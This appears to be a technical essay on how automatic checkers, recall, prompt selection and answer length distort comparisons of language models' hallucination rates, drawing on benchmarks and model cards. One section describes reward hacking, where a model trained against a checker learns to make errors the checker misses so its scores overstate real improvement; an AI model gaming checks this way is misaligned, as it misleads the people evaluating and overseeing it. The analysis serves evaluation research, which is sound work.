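In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) built "high-precision verifiers" for nine tasks and used them to compare 14 models. Each verifier checks every claim or other item in a response, and a model's hallucination score is the average share of items that fail. No reviewer removes the false alarms, so the accuracy of the scores depends on the accuracy of the verifiers.

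For summaries, the verifier agreed with human annotators on 91 of 100 claims. But ten of the 14 models had hallucination scores of 9% or lower on this task, with GPT-3.5 at 2% and GPT-4 at 3%. A verifier that is wrong on several claims in a hundred cannot reliably rank models this close together.

Some of HALoGEN's other verifiers look items up in a database, which is more accurate but can still produce false alarms. One checks whether the software packages a model imports appear in the main Python index. Ravichander and colleagues looked into some of the packages that failed this check and found that a few existed under another name, had been withdrawn from use, or were local files in someone's project.

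A verifier can also gain precision by checking something narrower. The verifier for scientific references looks up whether a cited title exists, but not whether the work supports the claim it is cited for. A model that cites real but irrelevant papers will therefore score well.

### What to publish with a precision figure

An evaluator who reports flag precision should also publish the number of flags and the number of claims for each model. Readers can then calculate the verified error rate without assuming that r/f is the same for every model. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which trains a model using a hallucination detector, defines useful measures: precision, recall, and the average numbers of errors caught and false alarms per text. If the texts differ in length, readers also need the number of claims.

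Evaluators should add up the flags from all responses before calculating precision. Suppose one response has a single flag, which is right, and another has nine flags, only one of which is right. Averaging the two precisions gives 56%, although only two of the ten flags (20%) are right. Responses without flags have no precision, so they drop out of the average. Zhang and Abernethy averaged precision by paper, and Claude reported no problem in 64.9% of the papers.

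The report should include the checker's threshold, because r and f both depend on it. For a checker that produces scores, the evaluator should publish the cut-off, and for a language model used as a checker, the full instructions and the model version. The report should also specify whether the threshold was the same for every model being compared or the evaluator adjusted it to produce a certain number of flags.

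Finally, readers need to know how the evaluator chose which flags to check. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. The average number of flagged mistakes in papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The researchers checked 316 flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

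This single figure covers all years and venues, so it does not show whether false alarms became more common. The increase at NeurIPS would disappear if precision had fallen by about 36%, for example from 95% in 2021 to 61% in 2025. A fall that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the increase. Verifying a separate random sample of flags from each year would show whether precision fell.

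Bianchi and colleagues took the 316 flags from 60 papers chosen at random among those with at least one potentially serious flagged mistake. Precision may therefore differ in papers where the checker flagged only minor mistakes, which were the majority.

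## Whether a checker catches the same share of every model's errors

Reviewers can confirm only the errors that a checker has flagged, so a model may do well in a comparison because the checker misses more of its mistakes. The checker's recall, the share of errors it flags, is unlikely to be exactly equal for two models because they make different mistakes. The ranking is wrong only if recall differs by more than an amount that an evaluator can calculate.

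### How large a difference reverses a ranking

The order reverses when the ratio of the recalls, r_A / r_B, is greater than the ratio of the verified error rates, y_A / y_B.

Because recall cannot exceed 100%, the ranking of two models sometimes holds even if the checker catches a larger share of one model's errors. Suppose model A has twice model B's verified error rate. If the checker catches at least half of B's errors, its recall on A's errors can be at most twice as high, so A's true error rate cannot be lower than B's. In general, if A's verified error rate is R times B's, the ranking is safe when recall on B is at least 1/R.

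| Ratio of verified error rates | Recall on B that would mean a tie, if recall on A is 80% | Recall on B that rules out a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 73% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 67% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 23% | 29% |

An evaluator therefore needs only a lower limit on recall for the model that looks better. Because confirmed errors also vary by chance, using the low end of the confidence interval for R is safer. With 100 confirmed errors for A and 50 for B, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, so recall on B should be at least 71%.

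A checker that misses most errors is more likely to rank models in the wrong order, because the ranking depends on the ratio between its recalls on different models. A 10-point gap gives a ratio of about 1.1 when the recalls are 90% and 80%, but a ratio of 2 when they are 20% and 10%. This is a drawback of making a checker very strict to avoid false alarms.

A checker's recall on a model is an average of its recall on each kind of error, weighted by how often the model makes that kind. The checker in the earlier example catches 80% of wrong dates and 40% of invented details. If 70% of A's errors are wrong dates and 30% are invented details, recall on A is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. If the proportions are reversed for B, recall on B is 52%, and the ratio of A's recall to B's is about 1.3.

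Even if all of A's errors were wrong dates and all of B's were invented details, the ratio would be 2. If the checker catches each kind of error equally often in both models' text, the ratio cannot exceed the checker's highest recall for any kind of error divided by its lowest. This limit is not much help when the checker misses almost all errors of one kind.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

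A checker that only looks up references catches a larger share of some models' errors than of others'. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues checked separately whether each cited source existed with the right details and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the share of claims that failed each check on research questions, with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Either |
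|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Suppose a checker flags only bad references, similar to the HALoGEN verifier that looks up whether a cited title exists. Even if it caught every bad reference, its recall on all failures would be the first column divided by the last. Turning on web search would lower that recall from 37% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and from 46% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

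This checker would exaggerate the benefit of searching. It would show GPT-5.2's failures falling by 77%, compared with 30% on the full check, and Opus 4.5's falling by 82%, compared with 65%.

Checking references alone would also hide the difference between the two models. With search on, their rates of bad references are 6.4% and 7.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance, since Fan and colleagues judged at most 1,500 claims per model. On the full check, GPT-5.2 fails almost 1.8 times as often as Opus 4.5. The reference checker doesn't show this difference because its recall is about twice as high for Opus 4.5.

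Fan and colleagues suggest that models handle references better because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. The models could not open PDF files from their search results. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude did and encyclopedic sources less often, which may explain why GPT had more unsupported content.

Not all of these failures are factual errors, because a claim failed even if the source supported part of it. The automatic judge also agreed with two human annotators less often on content (87.9% of about 120 claims) than on references (97.0%). Content mistakes at that rate are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 percentage points unless nearly all of them went against GPT-5.2.

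Checkers that do read about the content can have a milder version of the same weakness. SAFE, for example, may accept a false claim when an ambiguous search extract seems to support it, and Fan and colleagues expect this to happen more with niche or technical statements. A checker could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors from a model that writes about specialist details than from one that keeps to well-documented facts.

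### Copied wording and difficult cases

Recall can also depend on how a model phrases its claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic checkers on 11 collections of human-labelled claims. The checkers had to decide whether a document fully supported each claim. Godbole and Jia measured how closely a claim copied the document by the share of the claim's two-word sequences that also appeared in the document.

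In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source. For example, a model might copy a sentence from Marwick's obituary almost word for word but change Edinburgh to Glasgow. The checkers also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when the wording was very different from the source.

Reviewers check only the claims that were flagged, so they can remove false alarms but can't find the errors the checker missed. Suppose a checker catches 50% of the errors in copied text and 80% of those in paraphrased text. Model A copies and has an error rate of 3%, while model B paraphrases and has an error rate of 2%. The verified error rates are then 1.5% for A and 1.6% for B, so B looks slightly worse even though A's actual error rate is 50% higher.

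A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it catches the same share of every model's errors. The two best checkers, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%), which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags. Yet on 5 of 14 datasets (Godbole and Jia split one collection into four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these checkers were flagged by both.

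On one set of expert-written questions, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 53% of the unsupported claims and accepted 68% of the supported ones, while the MiniCheck model did nearly the opposite. An evaluator who switched between them would count different errors.

The checkers' mistakes also varied with the model that wrote the text. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 percentage points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones. These figures combine false alarms with missed errors, so they don't measure the difference in recall alone.

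Godbole and Jia then measured a checker's recall and false-alarm rate on one model's text and used them to correct its estimates for the other models. This should work well if both rates are the same for every model. The correction halved the average error in the estimates on one of four datasets, from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points. It made the estimates worse on the other three. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, for example, the average error rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points.

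Unequal recall may not be the only reason the correction did poorly. It did especially badly when the first model had made very few errors, because there were too few to measure recall precisely.

The rankings were more reliable than the estimates. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of model pairs wrong and the MiniCheck model got 20% wrong, but a pair counted as wrong if the checker found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or the reverse. When the human labels showed that one model was significantly better, none of the five checkers found the opposite. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most of the models were too similar to tell apart with the examples available.

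In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) also found a reasonable ranking of models despite poor checkers. They had people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label 750 summaries written by ten models from the same 75 passages. They chose passages where popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62%, and most were close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Most detectors erred mainly by accepting summaries that contained harmful hallucinations.

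Bao and colleagues compared the human labels for ten models with Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, which ranks models with an automatic detector. They ranked the models by the share of summaries labeled as having harmful hallucinations. Of the 45 pairs of models, 38 were in the same order in both rankings, 6 were in the opposite order, and one was tied in the human ranking. Three of the six reversals involved Qwen2.5-7B, which was seventh on the leaderboard and last by the human labels.

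The two results are compatible because the leaderboard also includes easier summaries, on which detectors do better. But Bao and colleagues chose cases where detectors disagreed, which left out most of the errors that every detector missed. If some models made more of those errors than others, neither ranking would show it.

The detectors in FaithBench are now old, but HalluPeer and the Nikkei study show that the recall of newer models still varies widely.

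### Checkers related to the model

A checker may have learned the same false facts as the model it checks, especially if both come from the same developer. If both learned the wrong date for the patent on Marwick's pigment, say 1952, the model will write that date and the checker will accept it. Giving the checker a search engine helps if it also looks up claims that match what it learned.

The studies described so far offer only indirect evidence about this. GPT-5.4 failed to confirm some of the real errors in its own cardiology answers, but an unrelated model might have failed on just as many. Fan and colleagues' judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models they tested. They compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on only ten responses, too few to tell whether it missed a larger share of the errors in related models' responses. Any such bias was too small to put GPT-5.2 ahead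 of Opus 4.5 when both could search.

An evaluator can look for the problem by running two checkers on both models' text, because the ratio of their confirmed errors on each text equals the ratio of their recalls. Suppose checker P comes from model A's developer and checker Q from model B's:

| | Errors confirmed in A's text | Errors confirmed in B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Checker P | 60 | 80 |
| Checker Q | 90 | 60 |
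| P's recall relative to Q's | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If each checker had the same recall on both models, the two figures in the bottom row would be equal, apart from chance. They differ by a factor of two, so at least one of the checkers misses a larger share of one model's errors. An evaluator using only P would conclude that B is worse, and one using only Q would conclude that A is worse.

Equal figures would not prove that recall is equal, because both checkers could miss the same errors. Still, the test takes little work beyond the extra reviewing. The evaluator can then combine the results, counting each error once even if both checkers found it.

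### Training a model against a checker

Developers also use checkers during training and reward a model for answers that pass. The model can earn that reward by making fewer errors or by making errors the checker misses.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test before training, and the checker catches 60 of them. Training removes 50 of those 60 but only 10 of the 40 that the checker missed. The model now makes 40 errors and the checker catches 10 of them, so recall has fallen from 60% to 25%. An evaluator using the same checker would see an 83% reduction in errors, but the real reduction was 60%.

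The model has improved, but comparing it with other models is now unfair. A competitor that also makes 40 errors but never trained against this checker would have 24 confirmed errors if the checker still caught 60% of that model's errors.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Features as Rewards* trains a model using small classifiers that, during training, read the original model's internal activity. The model in training therefore cannot raise its reward just by changing its own internal activity, but it could still learn to write things that the classifiers misjudge.

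Evaluators can reduce the problem by using a checker that none of the developers trained their models against. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

### Mistakes in papers from different years

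Bianchi and colleagues' study of published AI papers compares years instead of models, but it relies on the same premise. The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose by 55% between 2021 and 2025. This reflects a rise in real mistakes only if the checker's precision and recall did not change too much.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in five papers they had co-written. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six mistakes per copy, and ran the checker on every copy three times. It caught 60% of the mistakes overall, from 53.8% of wrong cross-references to 66.7% of mathematical mistakes. With 90 mistakes, the overall figure could be off by about ten percentage points either way, and chance could explain the differences between categories. Five papers are also too few to measure recall for each year.

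The number of real mistakes per paper is roughly

flags per paper × p / r

With a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 60% in both years, the estimated number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper is 5.3 in 2021 and 8.2 in 2025. The rise is still 55%, because precision and recall are the same in both years and cancel in the ratio. If only recall changed, it would have to be 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2021 for the rise to disappear.

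Bianchi and colleagues found smaller rises at ICLR, another large AI conference, and at TMLR, a machine-learning journal. The last column gives a change in recall, centred on 60%, that would cancel each rise:

| Venue | Flags per paper | Rise | Change in recall that would erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021 to 2025 | 3.8 to 5.9 | 55% | 48% to 75% |
| ICLR, 2018 to 2025 | 4.1 to 5.2 | 27% | 53% to 68% |
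| TMLR, 2022–23 to 2025 | 5.0 to 5.5 | 10% | 57% to 63% |

The NeurIPS rise would also disappear if recall and precision had both changed by smaller amounts, with recall rising from 54% to 67% and precision falling from 92% to 74%.

A change in the kinds of mistakes authors make could not account for the NeurIPS rise. Even if all mistakes had been wrong cross-references in 2021 and mathematical errors in 2025, the measured recalls would produce an increase of only 24%. Recall within each category could still have changed, for example because newer papers are easier for the checker to process.

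The share of errors the checker caught could also have fallen. The checker had no search tool and sometimes relied on what GPT-5 had learned in training. In one case, it caught a paper overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold. Fan and colleagues list GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, so the checker may miss similar mistakes about datasets released in 2025, in which case the real rise would be larger than 55%.

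NeurIPS did not require authors to include appendices in the main file until 2024–2025, so the checker also could not find mistakes in appendices that earlier authors had submitted separately. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and again found an increase, both in flagged mistakes per paper and in the share of papers with a potentially serious one.

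The rise at NeurIPS is therefore probably real, although it could be quite a bit smaller or larger than 55%. The rise at TMLR is much less certain, because a change in recall from 57% to 63% would erase it. Planting similar mistakes in papers from the first and last years would directly test whether recall changed.

### Conversations that users flagged

An evaluator's choice of prompts can favour one model even if the checker has equal recall on everything it reads. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. Its 2026 announcements report improvements on this test for several models in a row:

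- According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that responses contained an error 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, which explains the difference between the two figures.
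- GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such a test can make a newer model look better even when it is no more accurate. Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each makes an error on 100 of them. Both err on 40 prompts, and each errs alone on another 60. Users of the old model flag all 100 of its errors, and the developer tests both models on those 100 prompts.

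If the old model repeats its errors, it gets all 100 prompts wrong and the new model gets 40 wrong. The new model appears to make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. The new model's other 60 errors are on prompts that nobody flagged, so the test set contains all of the old model's errors but only 40% of the new model's. This has the same effect as unequal recall.

Models do not always repeat an error when asked again. If the old model repeated only 70 of its 100 errors, the new model would still seem to make 43% fewer errors than the old one. If the developer had collected flags from users of the new model instead, the comparison would have favored the old model by the same amount.

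OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it says the weaker results of two older models are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI's warning about the user-flagged conversations concerns absolute error rates, but selecting conversations this way can also distort the comparison between models.

Besides counting all of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, OpenAI measured how often the model repeated the error that a user had flagged. It made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 overall, but it repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Selection could explain this difference, because the flagged errors came from earlier models, but so could OpenAI having corrected known mistakes.

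The size of the advantage depends on which model's users raised the flags. If most of the flags concerned GPT-5.2, for example, neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 would have much of an advantage over the other, because neither made the original errors.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations that users had flagged, a smaller improvement than the 52.5% on high-stakes questions. If selection were the main reason for the improvements, the flagged conversations would probably have shown the larger one. But flagged conversations may be harder for every model, which would reduce the improvement and could hide the effect of selection.

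A fairer test would use a random sample of ordinary prompts, or equal numbers of flagged conversations from users of each model. OpenAI already uses roughly representative ChatGPT conversations to look for deceptive behaviour. It has the new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation, and an automatic judge labels the result.

This method suggested an increase in fabricated facts from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although the user-flagged conversations had shown an improvement. OpenAI cautions that the increase may not be real, because removing personal details from the conversations may cause false alarms and may affect the two models differently. Reviewers could identify the false alarms by verifying the flags, but they would still need to find out whether the judge misses a larger share of one model's fabrications than of the other's.

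## Comparing models that say different amounts

Even if reviewers judge every flag correctly and the checker catches the same share of each model's errors, the ranking can still depend on what the evaluator divides the errors by. Suppose model A makes 20 claims per answer, with an average of 1.0 false, and model B makes 8, with an average of 0.6 false. Suppose also that a fifth of each model's errors are serious, and that no answer contains more than one serious error.

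| Measure | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims as a share of all claims | 5% | 7.5% | How likely is a given claim to be false? |
| False claims per answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | How many errors will a reader meet in one answer? |
| Answers with at least one serious error | 20% | 12% | How often is it unsafe to rely on an answer as it stands? |

A is better on the first measure and worse on the other two. The first matters most to someone looking up a single fact, the second to an editor who has to correct whole answers, and the third to someone who will act on an answer without checking it.

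The third measure also depends on how errors cluster. If A's serious errors always came in pairs, only 10% of its answers would contain one, and A would look better than B. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested chatbots on questions about supplied documents, Gemini and ChatGPT each hallucinated in 40% of their answers. But Gemini's faulty answers averaged 4 hallucinations and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5, or 1.6 and 0.6 per answer overall. The measure hides that difference, though 10 answers from Gemini and 15 from ChatGPT are too few to show which chatbot is better.

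A ranking can also reverse in practice when we count answers instead of claims. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that search a legal text and have a language model write the answer. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a system using GPT-4 made 13.5 claims per answer and one using Mixtral made 6.0. The evidence contradicted or failed to support 2.9% of GPT-4's claims and 4.7% of Mixtral's, but 30.9% of GPT-4's answers contained at least one such claim, compared with 21.5% of Mixtral's. Chance could explain part of either gap.

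### Claims per response in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI's production-traffic chart gives the number of correct claims per response as well as the two error rates. Together with the share of incorrect claims, this is enough to estimate the number of incorrect claims per response:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (estimate) | Responses with a major error |
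|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 20.6% |

Both GPT-5 models gave fewer correct claims than the models they replaced. The drop was 6% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and 13% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. For gpt-5-main, the error rate per claim fell by 26%, but errors per response fell by about 38% because its responses also contained fewer claims.

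Making fewer claims probably does not explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o made about 1.3 more claims per response than gpt-5-main. If gpt-5-main had made that many more, roughly 30% of the added claims would have had to be false for it to make as many errors as GPT-4o. That is three times gpt-5-main's usual error rate. For gpt-5-thinking to make as many errors as o3, about 60% of the added claims would have had to be false.

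### Shorter answers, refusals and vaguer claims

You can't tell from flag precision or checker recall whether a model has started to say less. The odds formula for flag precision contains the error rate and the checker's two rates, but not the number of claims. If model A cut its answers from 20 claims to 10 and one claim in twenty was still false, its errors per answer would halve while flag precision stayed the same. If it dropped mainly its doubtful claims, flag precision would fall, just as it would if the model had become more knowledgeable. Checker recall is calculated only from the false claims in the text, so omitting a true fact cannot change it.

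Declining to answer has a similar effect. The GPT-5 card reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The last two columns follow from OpenAI's figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
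| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The tiny nano model made errors on a smaller share of all questions than gpt-5-thinking, but on a much larger share of the questions it attempted. gpt-5-thinking answered five times as many questions correctly. Declining to answer can also be an improvement. gpt-5-thinking-mini made about two-thirds fewer errors than o4-mini, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower.

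Other methods leave more questions unanswered. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) tested a technique that checks whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question before letting it respond. The answers became more accurate, but the models often attempted fewer than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts. Without the technique, the models attempted more than 90% in most tests.

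Vaguer claims are harder to notice because the number of claims may stay the same. If the model had written that Marwick studied in Scotland and that the firm patented her pigment in the 1950s, both claims would have been true. The paragraph would still contain eight claims, but its error rate would be zero instead of 25%.

One way to detect this is to measure how much each claim tells the reader. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, calculate the information in a claim as

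I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of all entities of that kind)

Of about 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. The scores depend on what Wikidata records, and they measure how rare a detail is rather than how useful it is, so an obscure detail about Marwick's pets could score higher than her profession.

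Goren and colleagues replace claims a model is unsure of with less specific ones. On biographies by GPT-5.2, this gave an error rate 36% lower than deleting the doubtful claims, averaged over different amounts of retained information. People and model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, so vaguer answers are not necessarily worse.

### F1@K and the choice of K

To give models credit for how much they say, Wei and colleagues combined SAFE's verdicts into a score called F1@K. For a response with S supported facts and N unsupported ones:

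- precision = S / (S + N)
- recall = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported facts that the evaluator wants in a response. A short, accurate answer has high precision but low recall, so it no longer gets a high score automatically.

The choice of K can decide the ranking. As long as S is no greater than K, the score simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). Suppose one response has 25 supported facts (S) and no unsupported ones (N), while another has 30 supported and 10 unsupported. The first response scores higher when K = 30 (0.91 versus 0.86), but the second scores higher when K = 100 (0.43 versus 0.40).

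Wei and colleagues report that rankings are relatively stable once K is large enough. This may be because the score approaches 2S/K as K grows, so it ranks models by their number of supported facts and almost ignores their errors.

Using a single K also sets the same target for every question. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones. In VeriScore, K is the median number of claims extracted from responses to a given dataset, so the target depends on how much the tested models write. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

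### Training on factual precision

Chen and colleagues also found that counting supported claims is not enough, because a model can add true claims that do not answer the question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write more factual answers, using VeriScore to check its claims.

Training on factual precision alone had side effects. When they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sample answers to each question, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for each. They report that optimising only for factuality can make answers much shorter and less detailed. In their published comparison of rewards, however, the answers contained more supported claims and the damage was to relevance:

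| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the trained model's answer. The reward for precision and detail produced the most precise answers in the table and the most supported claims, but GPT-4o chose them least often. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

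F1@K would rank the answers from models trained for precision and detail above those from models trained for precision and relevance, unless a filter removed the irrelevant claims. SAFE includes such a filter, and OpenAI's instructions for listing claims in answers to public test prompts also limit the list to relevant ones. But under those instructions, any claim whose subject is related to a subject in the prompt counts as relevant, so facts about immigration law might still be listed.

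### Lists of facts an answer should contain

Padding raises factual recall only if it includes a fact on the reference list. Liu and colleagues built such lists for the 1,096 prompts in their benchmark, FactRBench. For 649 prompts from real users, they collected the verified facts in answers by four language models. For the other 447, which came from Reddit, they took facts from highly rated human answers.

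Their clearest example is Llama-3.1-70B's answer to a question about why English was not the official language of the United States. The answer said that the country had no official language at the federal level, which was true until March 2025, but it never explained why. It scored 100% for precision and 33.7% for recall. The two measures disagreed less about whole models than about this answer. GPT-4o had the highest overall score on both, and larger models in a family mostly did better on both. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-32B had the highest precision, at 82.8%, but Mistral-123B had the highest recall, at 46.6% compared with Qwen's 44.1%.

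Measured coverage depends heavily on where the list of facts comes from. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts taken from models' answers and 17% of those taken from Reddit. The gap exists partly because GPT-4o was one of the four models whose answers supplied the first set of facts. People on Reddit also mention a wider variety of facts, many of which a good answer could leave out.

Jafari and colleagues address this last problem by weighting the facts. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total weight of all facts on the list. They found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full list.

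Their unweighted results on LongFact show what longer answers can buy:

| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

Gemini wrote the most and had the highest recall and the lowest precision of the six models tested. GPT-4o-mini covered almost as many of the facts with far fewer claims. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that models generally do much better on precision than on recall.

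Matching an answer to the list introduces further errors. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of an answer that calls the film director Federico Fellini only by his nickname, "Il Maestro". A program that compares words would miss the match, so a model that uses unusual wording could get a lower recall than it should. The program might also credit the answer with naming Ingmar Bergman because the answer mentions his son. Language models recognise paraphrases better, but when given two long texts together they sometimes match a reference fact to itself instead of to the answer.

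### Fixing the length

A simpler remedy is to give both models the same prompts and require answers of the same length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

They tested whether early mistakes caused later ones by making the first sentence of each biography less accurate. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2% compared with 90.8%). They concluded that the main cause was that GPT-4o ran out of facts it could state reliably and moved on to less certain ones.

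If the number of facts grew in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the facts added between 100 and 500 words were wrong, about twice the 5.5% rate in the 100-word biographies. If the same were true of ChatGPT responses, gpt-5-main would still have some advantage over GPT-4o, because its extra claims would have to be three times as likely to be wrong to eliminate that advantage.

Requiring answers of a fixed length can also skew the comparison. A short length lets every model keep to the facts it gets right most reliably, while a long one may force a model to pad answers that it would normally keep brief. Two 300-word answers can also contain very different numbers of claims. Testing several lengths shows whether the ranking depends on the length, and counting the claims shows whether the answers contain similar numbers of them.

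Fan and colleagues instead let responses be any length and check five random claims from each. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but the five claims still depend on what the model included in its response. A model can also make more claims and have a lower error rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced 1,267 claims for checking, out of a possible 1,500, and 46.4% failed. At its highest reasoning setting, it produced 1,477, and 25.7% failed.

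### Whether coverage belongs in the comparison

A reasonable objection to all of these remedies is that a measure of hallucination should count only what a model gets wrong, not what it leaves out. Fan and colleagues also argue for evaluating hallucination separately from other failures. Combining hallucination and completeness in one score can also hide errors, as when F1@K ranks a response with ten unsupported facts above one with none.

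This is a good argument against a combined score, but an evaluator still needs to know how much each model said. A model can have a lower error count because it knows more, or only because it attempts less, as gpt-5-thinking-nano did on SimpleQA. The evaluator can keep the error rate as the measure of hallucination and control for coverage, either by comparing models at similar coverage or by reporting both figures.

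When one model has both a lower error rate and higher coverage, it ranks higher regardless of how much a reader values each. On LongFact, GPT-4o-mini beats Llama-3.1-70B on both. The choice between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite depends on whether gaining 1.8 points of recall justifies losing 10 points of precision. Few readers would accept that trade for medical advice, but some might for a first list of leads to check.

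## Estimating the errors nobody flagged

Verifying flagged claims does not show how many of the claims the checker accepted are false. To estimate that number, an evaluator has to review a sample of the accepted claims, test the checker on errors planted in known places, or compare the errors that several checkers caught in the same text. Each method depends on a different assumption, and if that assumption fails, the checker's recall can look much higher than it is.

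### Reviewing a sample of accepted claims

The simplest method is to draw accepted claims at random and have reviewers judge them in the same way as the flags. Suppose the checker accepted N₀ claims, and reviewers find c errors in a random sample of m. The estimated number of missed errors is N₀ × c/m. If reviewers also confirmed V flags, the estimated recall is

r ≈ V / (V + N₀ × c/m)

Masimov and colleagues used a version of this method in their cardiology study. They asked GPT-5.4 to rejudge 300 claims that the checker had judged to be supported, and it disputed 11. The internist then reviewed all 11, plus 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

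| Accepted claims | In the 300 | Reviewed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 disputed the claim | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 did not dispute it | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

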